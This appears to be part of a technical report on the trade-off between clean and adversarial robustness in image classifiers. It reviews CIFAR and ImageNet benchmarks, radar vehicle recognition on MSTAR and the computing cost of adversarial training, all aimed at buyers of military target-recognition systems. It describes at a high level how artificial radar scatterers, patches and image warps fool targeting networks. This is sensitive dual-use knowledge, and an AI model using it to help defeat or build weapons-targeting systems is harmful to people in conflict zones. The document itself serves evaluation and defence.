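| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
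|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same design with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | The same design with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
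| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | not given |

The CIFAR-10 leader comes within about a percentage point of the standard model's clean accuracy, but it is a much larger network. An attack still makes it misclassify a fifth of all images, in addition to the 6% it gets wrong without an attack.

MeanSparse adds operations to an already trained robust model to suppress small variations in its internal signals. *MeanSparse* (2024) claims a record CIFAR-10 accuracy of 72.08% against AutoAttack, up from 71.07% for the unmodified model. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 68.94% under an attack adapted to the added operations, which is below the unmodified model's 71.07%. The later version in the table also loses its first place under an adaptive attack. The ImageNet model may therefore be less robust than its 62.12% suggests.

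Robust models can also lose more accuracy outdoors than tests on clean images suggest. In a demonstration, Croce and colleagues ran a standard model and three robust ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The standard model classified 74.4% correctly, and the robust ones 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The robust models trailed by 36 to 52 points in fog, compared with 5 to 9 points on clear images. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training does help on average across the full set of simulated corruptions, so fog may be an unusually bad case. A buyer whose sensor has to work in fog should still ask for the gap on foggy images.

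### Four ways of moving the balance

The table shows CIFAR-10 results before and after four changes a developer can make. The figures for the training budget come from Hou and Liu (2026), *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. Those for extra images and MixedNUTS come from RobustBench, and the last row comes from *Robust Alignment*. Robust accuracy is measured at 8/255 against AutoAttack or a stronger attack.

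| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the training budget to 4/255 | 84.07% → 88.51% | 31.29% → 26.78% | Exchange |
| Add real training images | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% | Both rise |
| Combine with a standard classifier (MixedNUTS) | 93.25% → 95.19% | 70.69% → 69.71% | Exchange |
| Robust Alignment | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% | Both rise slightly |

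The top and bottom rows start from the same small network, ResNet-18, after ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, but one group reports a robust accuracy of 31% and the other 47%. Part of the difference may come from when training stopped, because adversarially trained networks can lose robust accuracy late in training, and the second group kept the version that did best against PGD. The difference of 15 points is larger than the effect of any change in the table, so a supplier's improvement over its own baseline means little if the baseline is poor.

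### A smaller training budget

Hou and Liu trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different budget, and attacked them all with AutoAttack:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.09% | 2.21% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 71.31% | 7.12% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 75.03% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 74.22% | 26.78% |
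| 8/255 | 84.07% | 68.10% | 31.29% |

Training with a smaller perturbation budget raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy at 8/255, much as a smaller $\beta$ does in TRADES. As the budget grows, robust accuracy rises less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raises robust accuracy at 8/255 by 8.8 points, while going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points and raises robust accuracy by only 4.5.

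Training against too strong an attack can lower both clean and robust accuracy. If the enemy can make alterations of at most 2/255, the model trained at 8/255 is 7 points less accurate than the model trained at 2/255, with or without an attack. A buyer who asks for the largest perturbation budget as a precaution may therefore get a model that is less accurate against the attacks it actually meets.

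Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation of why large budgets are so costly. At each training step, the loss on the clean images and the loss on the altered images each have a gradient, which shows how to change the weights. Call the gradients $g_c$ and $g_a$. If they point in different directions, a step that improves one loss may make the other worse. Xue and colleagues measure the conflict as

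$$\mu = \|g_c\| \, \|g_a\| \, \big(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\big)$$

and prove that for images with $d$ values and a per-pixel budget $\varepsilon$, it is at most of order $d^2\varepsilon^2$. Halving the budget therefore cuts this upper limit to a quarter. The actual conflict may be well below the limit, but they say that it also grew with the budget in their experiments.

They also propose a training method that turns $g_a$ towards $g_c$ when the two diverge too far. For ResNet-18, they report that it raises clean accuracy from 82.4% to 86.6% and robust accuracy against PGD from 47.0% to 74.4%. The robust figure is more likely to reflect a weak attack than a real gain of that size. The same model still scores 70.3% when the attack's budget is four times as large, and no 18-layer ResNet on RobustBench exceeds 58.5% at 8/255, even when trained on 100 million synthetic images.

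### More clean images in training

Hou and Liu also try to cover all five budgets with a single network. They add a small module that takes the expected budget as input and rescales the network's internal signals to suit it. During training they draw the budget at random, and they can draw a budget of 0, the clean setting, more often.

For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, raising the share of clean draws from 20% to 50% increased clean accuracy only from 94.19% to 94.91% but lowered robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255 from 48.27% to 43.71%. The trade-off was much more favorable on CIFAR-100, where the same change added 3.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.7 points of robust accuracy. With the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a moderate increase to 43% raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 93.85% and robust accuracy from 43.45% to 45.16%.

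All these figures assume that someone has set the network to match the strength of the attack. The ResNet-18's robust accuracy at 8/255 is 11.68% if it stays on its clean setting, and its clean accuracy is 87.44% if it stays on the 8/255 setting. A force could switch settings according to the threat it expects, but an enemy who attacked while the network was on the clean setting would usually succeed. Hou and Liu leave the problem of an unknown attack strength to future work.

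Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats ordinary adversarial training at every budget and under all three attacks they used. Their own results against AutoAttack contradict this. At a budget of 8/255, their ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 25.28%, compared with 31.29% after ordinary adversarial training. For the WideResNet, the figures are 24.47% and 37.51%. The high clean accuracy therefore comes partly from giving up robust accuracy, a trade-off that the tests with PGD did not reveal.

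### More images, real or synthetic

Adding images is the most reliable way to raise both accuracies. The table of four changes compares two networks of the same design from one 2020 paper, one of which was trained with extra real images. On CIFAR-100, extra images raised clean accuracy in the same paper from 60.86% to 69.15% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%. This fits the finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robust accuracy requires more examples than clean accuracy. But extra images help standard models too, so a gap can remain even when both accuracies rise, as Raghunathan and colleagues found.

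A developer who cannot collect more images can generate them. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, learns from the existing training images and produces new ones for each class. RobustBench does not count these as extra data. Its entries for the WideResNet-28-10 suggest that the quality of the generator matters more than the number of images:

| Synthetic images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
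|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2021 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 20 million | 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

The networks come from three different papers, so other changes in training may account for some of the improvement.

Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, likewise attributes the CIFAR-10 records of the time to 50 million additional images, and good results on ImageNet to larger networks. Both increase the computation required.

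Synthetic images may help less with rare targets. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 has 5,000 real examples of each class. If a force had only thirty pictures of a new launcher, the generator would have to produce views from angles the pictures don't show, and any inaccurate images would enter the training data labelled "launcher".

### Combining a robust and a standard classifier

MixedNUTS (Bai et al., 2024) runs a standard and a robust network on the same image, rescales the class scores, and then mixes them. The rescaling gives the robust network more influence when it is confident. A robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. The standard network's output can therefore determine the answer on a clean image that is difficult for the robust network, while the robust network's output can often outweigh the standard network's mistake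 on an altered image.

The robust half appears to be a WideResNet-70-16 that RobustBench also lists on its own, so the results can be compared with and without mixing. On CIFAR-10, mixing raises clean accuracy by 1.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.0 point. On CIFAR-100, it raises clean accuracy from 75.22% to 83.08% and lowers robust accuracy from 42.66% to 41.80%. The trade-off remains, but it is very favourable. The robust figures come from an attack adapted to the combination, so they are more trustworthy than results from AutoAttack alone.

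An earlier method by Bai and colleagues adds a third network to control the mixing. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 85.21%, which is 2.1 points higher than that of MixedNUTS, and its robust accuracy is 38.72%, which is 3.1 points lower.

MixedNUTS needs no further training of either network, so a supplier could adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy later. However, the system has to run two large networks on every image. This may be acceptable in a ground station, but a small drone may not have the computing power or the time.

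### Robust Alignment

*Robust Alignment* (Yanyun Wang and colleagues, April 2026) examines training images close to a boundary between classes, defined as those an attack can cause the model to misclassify with a tenth of the normal perturbation budget. Altering these images less during training hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Altering all the other images less removed much of the model's robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude that altering the boundary images at full strength complicates the boundary without making the model more robust.

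Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed alteration for the boundary images. It also adds a penalty, for which the developer makes two variants of each training image, attacks both and blends the two altered images. The penalty grows with the difference between the model's output for this blend and the same blend of its outputs for the unaltered variants. This encourages the output to change smoothly as the image changes.

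Robust Alignment raises both accuracies slightly. On CIFAR-10 the ResNet-18 gains 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 of robust accuracy, averaged over three training runs. For a WideResNet-28-10 the gains are 0.05 and 0.8 points, and the change in clean accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 the ResNet-18 gains 2.0 and 0.6 points, while the WideResNet gains only robust accuracy. The standard ResNet-18 that Hou and Liu trained on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 95.09%, so Robust Alignment closes less than a tenth of the gap of about 12 points in clean accuracy.

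Wang and colleagues also tested a variant with a different loss function. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 is slightly more accurate against PGD with this variant than with the basic version, but its clean accuracy is 4 points lower and its accuracy against AutoAttack is no better.

### Vision-language encoders

Some newer recognition systems start from a vision-language encoder, a network trained on captioned pictures to give an image and a matching description similar numerical codes. A user can name a new class in words instead of training a classifier for it. A developer can make such an encoder more robust by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on altered images.

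The loss of clean accuracy may persist in these encoders. VanillaBench does not test them, and the closest evidence comes from models that do not link images to text, so it may not apply. Xue and colleagues started with an image network that was already robust and fine-tuned it on photographs of bird species and dog breeds, training only small added modules. The balance between clean and robust accuracy still varied with the settings. Hou and Liu found a much smaller loss when they trained a text classifier to withstand word substitutions. Its clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.1%, while its accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 7.9% to 23.3%.

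The loss should be easier to measure in a fine-tuned encoder than in most VanillaBench models, because the encoder before fine-tuning is an exact standard reference. A supplier can run both versions on the same military images. The test should include classes absent from the fine-tuning images. Recognising such classes is the main reason to buy the encoder, and average accuracy on familiar classes would not show whether it can still do so.

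## What has been measured in military target recognition

Studies of radar images have reported losses of clean accuracy ranging from zero to about 2.5 percentage points, which are smaller than those reported for photographs. Most of the radar studies use one public dataset, MSTAR, on which standard models usually classify 96% to 99% of test images correctly. A loss is hard to detect when accuracy is this high, and flaws in MSTAR could also hide one.

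### The MSTAR dataset

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) was a research programme funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its radar images were released in the late 1990s. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports that a radar from Sandia National Laboratories imaged each vehicle from all sides, about one degree apart, at a resolution of one foot. A seven-metre tank is therefore only about 23 resolution cells long. Each image measures 128 by 128 pixels and contains a single vehicle.

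The usual test has ten classes, including the T62 and T72 tanks, the BTR60 and BTR70 personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. The training set has 2,747 images, with between 232 and 299 per class, taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17°. The 2,425 test images were taken at 15°.

Peng and colleagues list one serial number per class, so the test images apparently show the same individual vehicles as the training images, from an angle two degrees lower. A network could score well by recognising one particular T72. MSTAR also has harder test sets, with larger changes of angle and different versions of a vehicle, but Peng and colleagues used only the standard one.

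### Why a high score can hide a loss

The ground around a vehicle also reflects radar, and in MSTAR these echoes, called clutter, help reveal the vehicle's class. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that the background stays the same between training and test images, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, describe networks that overfit the clutter. A survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), counts this among the dataset's major deficiencies. Another is that researchers know all the test images in advance and can tune their methods to them.

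*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) collects earlier measurements of how much recognition networks rely on background clutter. A network trained on clutter alone was right more than 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten classes. Another network, with an accuracy of 97.6%, relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. When experimenters swapped the clutter in the test images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

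Suppose adversarial training makes a network ignore a faint detail that separates two similar vehicles. The network would confuse them more often in the field. On MSTAR, it might still tell them apart by the ground they were parked on, and its clean accuracy would hardly change. Relying on the background could also inflate robust accuracy. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "negative robustness" for models that seem robust only because they rely on the background instead of the vehicle.

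Differences between laboratories are another problem. These are the clean accuracies that four groups report on MSTAR for the same design, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50:

| Study | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fein-Ashley, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* | 90.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | 96.4% |
| *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of simulated physical attacks | 99.2% |
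| Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FACTUAL* | 99.6% |

Part of the spread comes from differences between the tests. *SAIPAS* split the images at random, so many test images have a near-identical neighbour in the training set, one degree away. But the first and last studies share several researchers, the same 2,425 test images and the same method of enlarging the training set, and they still differ by 9 points. A supplier who compared its robust model with another group's standard model could therefore report very different gaps depending on which group it chose.

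### The scattering-model study

Peng and colleagues designed their attack for an enemy who could alter the vehicle but had no access to the radar's software. A radar image of a vehicle is roughly the sum of the echoes from its strongly reflecting parts, such as corners and flat plates. The attack adds one, two or three artificial reflectors, called scatterers, and calculates their echoes with a standard formula. It then adjusts their position, brightness, length and orientation to raise the network's loss, starting from 100 arrangements and improving each for up to 90 steps. No scatterer may be brighter than the vehicle itself. Against eight ordinarily trained networks, one scatterer caused a wrong answer 53.7% of the time on average, and three did so 87.2% of the time. These tests added the calculated echoes to existing images and did not involve mounting reflectors on a real tank.

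The defence experiments used AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, trained in three ways: normally, with three scatterers added to every training image, and with PGD at a budget of 4/255.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
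| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower than the baseline for the network trained on scatterers and 1.6 points lower for the one trained on PGD, or about 17 and 39 extra mistakes on 2,425 images. The smaller difference could be chance, since the study reports one figure per network and no spread over repeated training runs. The larger one is probably real, and it nearly doubles the number of mistakes, from about 46 to 85.

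Training against one attack does not protect the network against the other. PGD training leaves it almost as easy to fool with scatterers as before, and training on scatterers lowers accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%. A buyer who gave up 1.6 points of clean accuracy for robustness to PGD would therefore gain almost no protection against an enemy with metal reflectors.

The robust accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because they come from 1,000 test images that all eight ordinary networks classify correctly, which leaves out the difficult ones. The study also tested the defence only on AConvNet, which was unusually hard to fool. In a separate comparison with a budget of about 1.4/255, PGD fooled the ordinary AConvNet on 5.3% of images, the lowest rate of the eight, while it fooled MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 on every image. A network that already resists small alterations may lose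 less clean accuracy when a developer makes it robust.

Other measurements in the study suggest that scatterers are the more serious threat. At these small budgets, PGD alterations computed for one network fooled a different one only 1.3% of the time on average, compared with 25.7% for three scatterers. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut PGD's success rate from 53.8% to 7.6%, but scatterers still succeeded 62.7% of the time. PGD alterations with a larger budget would probably survive better.

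The study also gives some evidence that networks do not rely mainly on the background. Single scatterers that started on the vehicle or its radar shadow succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 20.9% for those that started in the clutter. However, a bright point is a poor imitation of clutter texture, so the networks could still be using the background as a shortcut.

### FACTUAL

Wang and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and the Army Research Laboratory, report no loss of clean accuracy. Their method, FACTUAL, trains a ResNet-50 in two stages. It makes two altered copies of each training image, one with PGD at 8/255 across the whole image and one with three scatterers on the vehicle. In the first stage, the network learns to give similar internal representations to all images of a class, altered or not, and different ones to images of other classes. The second stage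 adds a simple classifier and trains the whole network on the class labels.

Over the two kinds of attack combined, robust accuracy is 44.5% for the standard network and 94.4% for the robust one. Clean accuracy is 99.6% for the standard network and 99.7% for the robust one, a difference of two or three images that is best read as no change. One likely reason is that a third of the training images are unaltered. Wang and colleagues say that training only on altered images would give the highest robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

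FACTUAL's robust accuracy against PGD alone is 89.6%. If the test contained equal numbers of images from each attack, its accuracy against scatterers must have been about 99%, which is hard to reconcile with the 46.3% that Peng and colleagues measured for a network trained specifically against three scatterers. The most likely explanation is that FACTUAL was tested against a weaker attack, which adjusted the scatterers for 10 rounds, while Peng and colleagues used up to 90 rounds from 100 starting points. The networks and the formulas for the scatterers also differ, so only a stronger test of FACTUAL can show whether the attack explains the gap.

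The *FACTUAL* paper also lists a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, whose clean and robust accuracies are both 60.47%, which would be a loss of nearly 40 points in clean accuracy if correct. The figure comes from an older study, and two accuracies that match to the second decimal look more like a failed training run or a copying error than a measurement. It is also far below the clean accuracies of 92.3% to 97.6% that Wickramasinghe and colleagues more recently got from three networks trained on MSTAR with plain PGD at 8/255.

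### Other radar results

*Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, 2018), an early study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used simulated radar images of four shapes, such as cones and cylinders, and altered the received radar signal before turning it into an image. Training with a single-step attack lowered clean accuracy from 89.6% to 87.1%. The smallest alteration that fooled the network grew by about 6%, hardly more than the variation between repeated runs. Also teaching the network to give similar codes to similar targets raised clean accuracy to 88.9%, about 3 points below the 92.1% that the same technique gave without the attack.

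The three networks of Wickramasinghe and colleagues had robust accuracies of 75% to 84% on MSTAR. On a harder dataset of ships, with 500 training images in five classes, they had clean accuracies of 45% to 55% and robust accuracies of 39% to 42%. The study compares these networks with compressed versions of themselves, so it does not give a clean-accuracy gap. Peng and colleagues also tested one of the designs, AlexNet, and with ordinary training it had a clean accuracy of 96.3% on the same MSTAR test. That would make the gap about 4 points, but this is a very rough estimate because ResNet-50 results vary so much between laboratories.

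*SRAW-Attack* reports lower robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues bend the image instead of changing its brightness. They move nine control points, allowing more movement in the background than on the vehicle. They tested this and eight other attacks on a ResNet trained with PGD. Ordinary PGD changed 48% of the network's correct answers on MSTAR to wrong ones, and the bending attack changed 63%, so its robust accuracy was at most 52% and 37% respectively. They do not give the defended network's clean accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much clean accuracy it lost in gaining this modest robustness. They say that producing such a distortion physically is still difficult.

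*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does not use adversarial training. The system takes an image that may have been tampered with, generates new views of the same vehicle from random angles, classifies each view and takes a majority vote. On 500 MSTAR images, clean accuracy is 90.0% without the defence, 85.1% with one generated view and 94.7% with ten. Accuracy against PGD attacks rises from zero without the defence to 94.2% with ten views.

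The evidence that this avoids the trade-off is weak. The largest perturbation budget is 0.005 of the brightness range, or about 1.3/255. The attacks target only the classifier, and Brignac and colleagues leave attacks that account for the view generator to future work. The baseline is also odd, because in the same table, adding random noise of about half a brightness level raises the undefended classifier's clean accuracy from 90.0% to 99.5%. Noise that faint should change very little. If the classifier's true clean accuracy is 99.5%, the generated views lower it by nearly 5 points.

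### Why the losses are smaller than on photographs

| Study | Standard model, clean | Defended model, clean | Gap | Accuracy of defended model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin and colleagues, simulated shapes | 89.6% | 87.1% | −2.5 | not given |
| Peng and colleagues, scatterers | 98.1% | 97.4% | −0.7 | 46.3% (three scatterers) |
| Peng and colleagues, PGD | 98.1% | 96.5% | −1.6 | 86.5% (PGD, 4/255) |
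| Wang and colleagues | 99.6% | 99.7% | +0.1 | 94.4% (PGD at 8/255 and scatterers) |
| Brignac and colleagues, ten views | 90.0% | 94.7% | +4.7 | 94.2% (PGD, about 1.3/255) |

For photographs, the average gap in clean accuracy between robust models and standard models of the same design ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points in VanillaBench. Place recognition networks, which work out where a photograph was taken, lose a similar amount. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports that only three passes of plain adversarial training lowered the share of correct first matches by 9.5 points in one network and 6.9 in another.

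The number of classes cannot be the main reason, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, as MSTAR does, and its average gap at 8/255 was 7.6 points.

The perturbation budget explains some of the difference. Peng and colleagues trained with 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Clean accuracy is sensitive to this setting. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a larger budget late in training reduced clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, while robust accuracy barely changed. But the ResNet-18 that Hou and Liu trained on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy, four times as much as AConvNet on MSTAR.

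Testing with weak attacks raises measured robust accuracy but does not change clean accuracy. None of the defended radar networks in the table has a reported result against AutoAttack, so the high figures in the last column are upper bounds.

The best explanation for the small loss of clean accuracy is that the data are easy. A standard model that misclassifies 2% of images relies on features that separate the classes almost perfectly, and some of those features remain useful under the attack. In the TRADES experiments, models also lost very little clean accuracy on handwritten digits, another easy task.

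At 4/255, adversarial training multiplied the clean error rate by 1.8 on MSTAR (from 1.9% to 3.5%) and by 2.3 on CIFAR-10 (from 4.9% to 11.5%). The two datasets are therefore closer in relative error increase than in percentage points lost. Nobody has shown that the MSTAR ratio carries over to harder images. If it did, and a standard model got 20% of vehicles wrong in the field, the robust version would get about 37% wrong. A buyer should not assume that the 1.6-point loss on MSTAR would be the same on a real sensor.

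Much of this can be tested with public data. A laboratory could train a standard and a robust network on MSTAR and compare them on the harder test sets and on images with swapped clutter. If the accuracy gap between the networks were larger there than on the standard test set, the standard test would have understated it. Fein-Ashley and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of five networks on three radar datasets, found that a different network did best on each, and concluded that one dataset is not enough to judge a model.

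### Detection, patches and people

These radar studies all test classification of images that already contain one target, but a drone or satellite has to find the vehicle first. Developers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). They count a reported box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true position enough. For each class, they rank the boxes by confidence, plot precision against recall down the list, and measure the area under the curve. The mAP is the average of these areas. Clean mAP and mAP under attack would be the counterparts of clean and robust accuracy, but none of the radar studies reports them. Their results do not transfer to detection, because an attack on a detector can hide a vehicle or cause false detections in an empty field. Neither error is possible on MSTAR, where every image contains a vehicle and the network must choose one of ten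 classes.

A limit on how much each pixel can change does not suit patches or camouflage, which can change a limited area by any amount. Peng and colleagues tried LaVAN, a patch attack developed for photographs, on their eight ordinary networks. It caused wrong answers on 38.9% of images on average, from 2.7% for VGG11 to 93.8% for DenseNet121. They did not test the patch on their two defended networks, so the trade-off for patches was not measured. None of the defence studies above included tests of camouflage such as nets or paint.

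None of the studies also measured clean and robust accuracy on operational images, in a fielded system or with an operator checking the output. The images came from a 1990s measurement programme or a simulator, and the networks ran in laboratories. An operator could change both accuracy figures. The operator might notice three bright points that do not belong on a lorry, or might accept the answer because the software reports high confidence. When three scatterers caused the ordinary AConvNet to misclassify targets, its average confidence in the wrong class was 91%. After training on scatterers, it was still 81%.

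## The extra computing cost

Robustness also requires extra computing power, both in training and in use. The developer needs it on the ground every time it trains or updates the model. Once the model is running on a drone, missile or satellite, it uses more time and electricity to classify each image.

### Why ten attack steps cost about eleven times as much

In a forward pass, the computer runs a batch of images through the network to get class scores. In a backward pass, it works back from the loss to find how each weight or pixel affects it. Ordinary training needs one pass of each kind per batch. PGD with $K$ steps needs a forward and a backward pass at every step to find out which way to shift the pixels, and the weight update then needs one more of each:

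$$\text{cost of adversarial training} \approx (K+1) \times \text{cost of ordinary training}$$

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Teymourian and colleagues also count eleven forward-backward passes per batch for ten-step PGD, compared with two for single-step training and one for ordinary training.

Eleven times is a slight overestimate, because the passes in an attack take less computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the arithmetic operations in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A backward pass that updates the weights takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, but one that only computes the effect of each pixel takes about as many as a forward pass. Ordinary training therefore takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, and each attack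 step takes 2. Training with ten-step PGD takes 23, or 7.7 times as many as ordinary training. TRADES, which also runs the unaltered images through the network, takes 27, or 9 times as many.

These multiples are for the same network and number of images. Robust models also benefit from larger networks and more images, so the total computation can be much higher.

### Free and single-step training

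The methods that need the least computing use fewer attack steps or get more use out of each pass. In "free" training, a single backward pass computes both the pixel changes and the weight update. The developer repeats each batch several times so that the pixel changes build up, and goes through the full dataset fewer times to compensate. With eight repeats and an eighth as many runs through the dataset, the method takes as much computing as ordinary training.

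Single-step training keeps the separate weight update but alters the images only once. Teymourian and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using an 18-layer network:

| Training method | Pairs of passes per batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 92.94% | 0.00% |
| Free | one per repeat, over fewer epochs | 77.53% | 42.23% |
| Single-step | 2 | 83.80% | 0.00% |
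| Single-step from a random start | 2 | 82.61% | 42.48% |
| SORA | 2 | 79.90% | 43.83% |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 83.78% | 42.30% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 79.37% | 46.15% |

Ten-step PGD takes almost four times as much computing as two-step PGD. It gives robust accuracy 3.9 points higher and clean accuracy 4.4 points lower than two-step PGD does. The number of steps therefore also shifts the balance between the two accuracies, and a supplier may choose fewer steps to save money.

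The plain single-step model has no robust accuracy because of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse described earlier. The single step always has the same length, so the altered images are always the same distance from the originals. The network can learn to classify these images correctly but still misclassify some that are closer to the originals, which a multi-step attack easily finds.

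Clean accuracy does not fall during this collapse, so a supplier who tests only clean accuracy and the single-step attack would not notice it. The collapse is also hard to predict from one network to another. Starting the step from a random point prevented it in the network above, but in a ResNet-18 the same method had an average robust accuracy of 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20 points, which suggests that some training runs collapsed and others did not. In a larger WideResNet-28, robust accuracy fell to 0.00%.

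### SORA

Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA to prevent the collapse by varying the step length. SORA compares each pixel's effect on the loss before and after the step. If that effect has hardly changed, the loss is rising steadily and the next step can be long, but if it has changed a lot, the next step should be shorter. The weight update already produces most of what the second measurement requires, so the method needs no extra passes. SORA also draws a random step length for each pixel, up to the calculated maximum.

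On CIFAR-10, SORA needs less than a fifth as many passes as ten-step PGD, with robust accuracy 2.3 points lower and clean accuracy 0.5 points higher. N-FGSM, an older single-step method, does about as well on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images with fine textures and similar classes, SORA reaches 35.54% robust accuracy, while N-FGSM and another recent method both fall below 2%. Radar images of similar vehicles may be closer to PathMNIST than to CIFAR-10, but Teymourian and colleagues did not test any.

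SORA's memory use grows with batch size, as in ordinary training. ELLE, another method that avoids the collapse on PathMNIST, takes twice as long to train and uses three times as much memory.

Tuning a fast method can use up all the computation it saves. Tuning N-FGSM's settings raised its accuracy against ten-step PGD on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but the same settings lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. Finding them took seven training runs, each with two pairs of passes per batch. That makes fourteen pairs per batch in total, more than a single training run with ten-step PGD. SORA used the same settings on every dataset.

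### Sparse fine-tuning

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* aims to reduce the memory that adversarial training needs rather than the time it takes. Its method, SAFT, starts with a network already trained on ordinary photographs. SAFT makes one pass through the training data to find the weights that adversarial training would change most. It then trains only those weights, under 4% of the total, and freezes the rest.

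These are the results for ViT-B, a network with 85 million weights, on CIFAR-10:

| | All weights | SAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 6.55 GiB | 5.58 GiB |
| Time for 40 passes through the data | 4.86 hours | 4.84 hours |
| Clean accuracy | 85.04% | 82.55% |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 41.16% | 41.61% |

SAFT saves 15% of the memory but almost no time, because the computer still calculates the change for every weight before discarding most of the results. The pass that selects the weights adds about 7 minutes. Losing 2.5 points of clean accuracy to save 1 GiB is not worthwhile unless the network would not fit on the hardware without that saving. The saving grows with the size of the network and could reach an estimated 4.5 GiB for the largest version of this design. On a smaller version, SAFT lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and robust accuracy by 2.

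### What more computing buys

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. In its simplest form, for synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results ($\beta$ is not the TRADES weight). A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ stays constant. The fit also shows that a developer with good synthetic images should increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate, so ten times the computing power is best used for a network and a dataset that are each about three times larger.

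They followed this rule to train the CIFAR-10 leader mentioned earlier. Its robust accuracy of 73.71% was 3 points above the previous record, and training it took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. According to the formula, robust accuracy will keep rising slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which they estimated as 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. That is up to a billion times the computation used for their record model, for about 16 more points.

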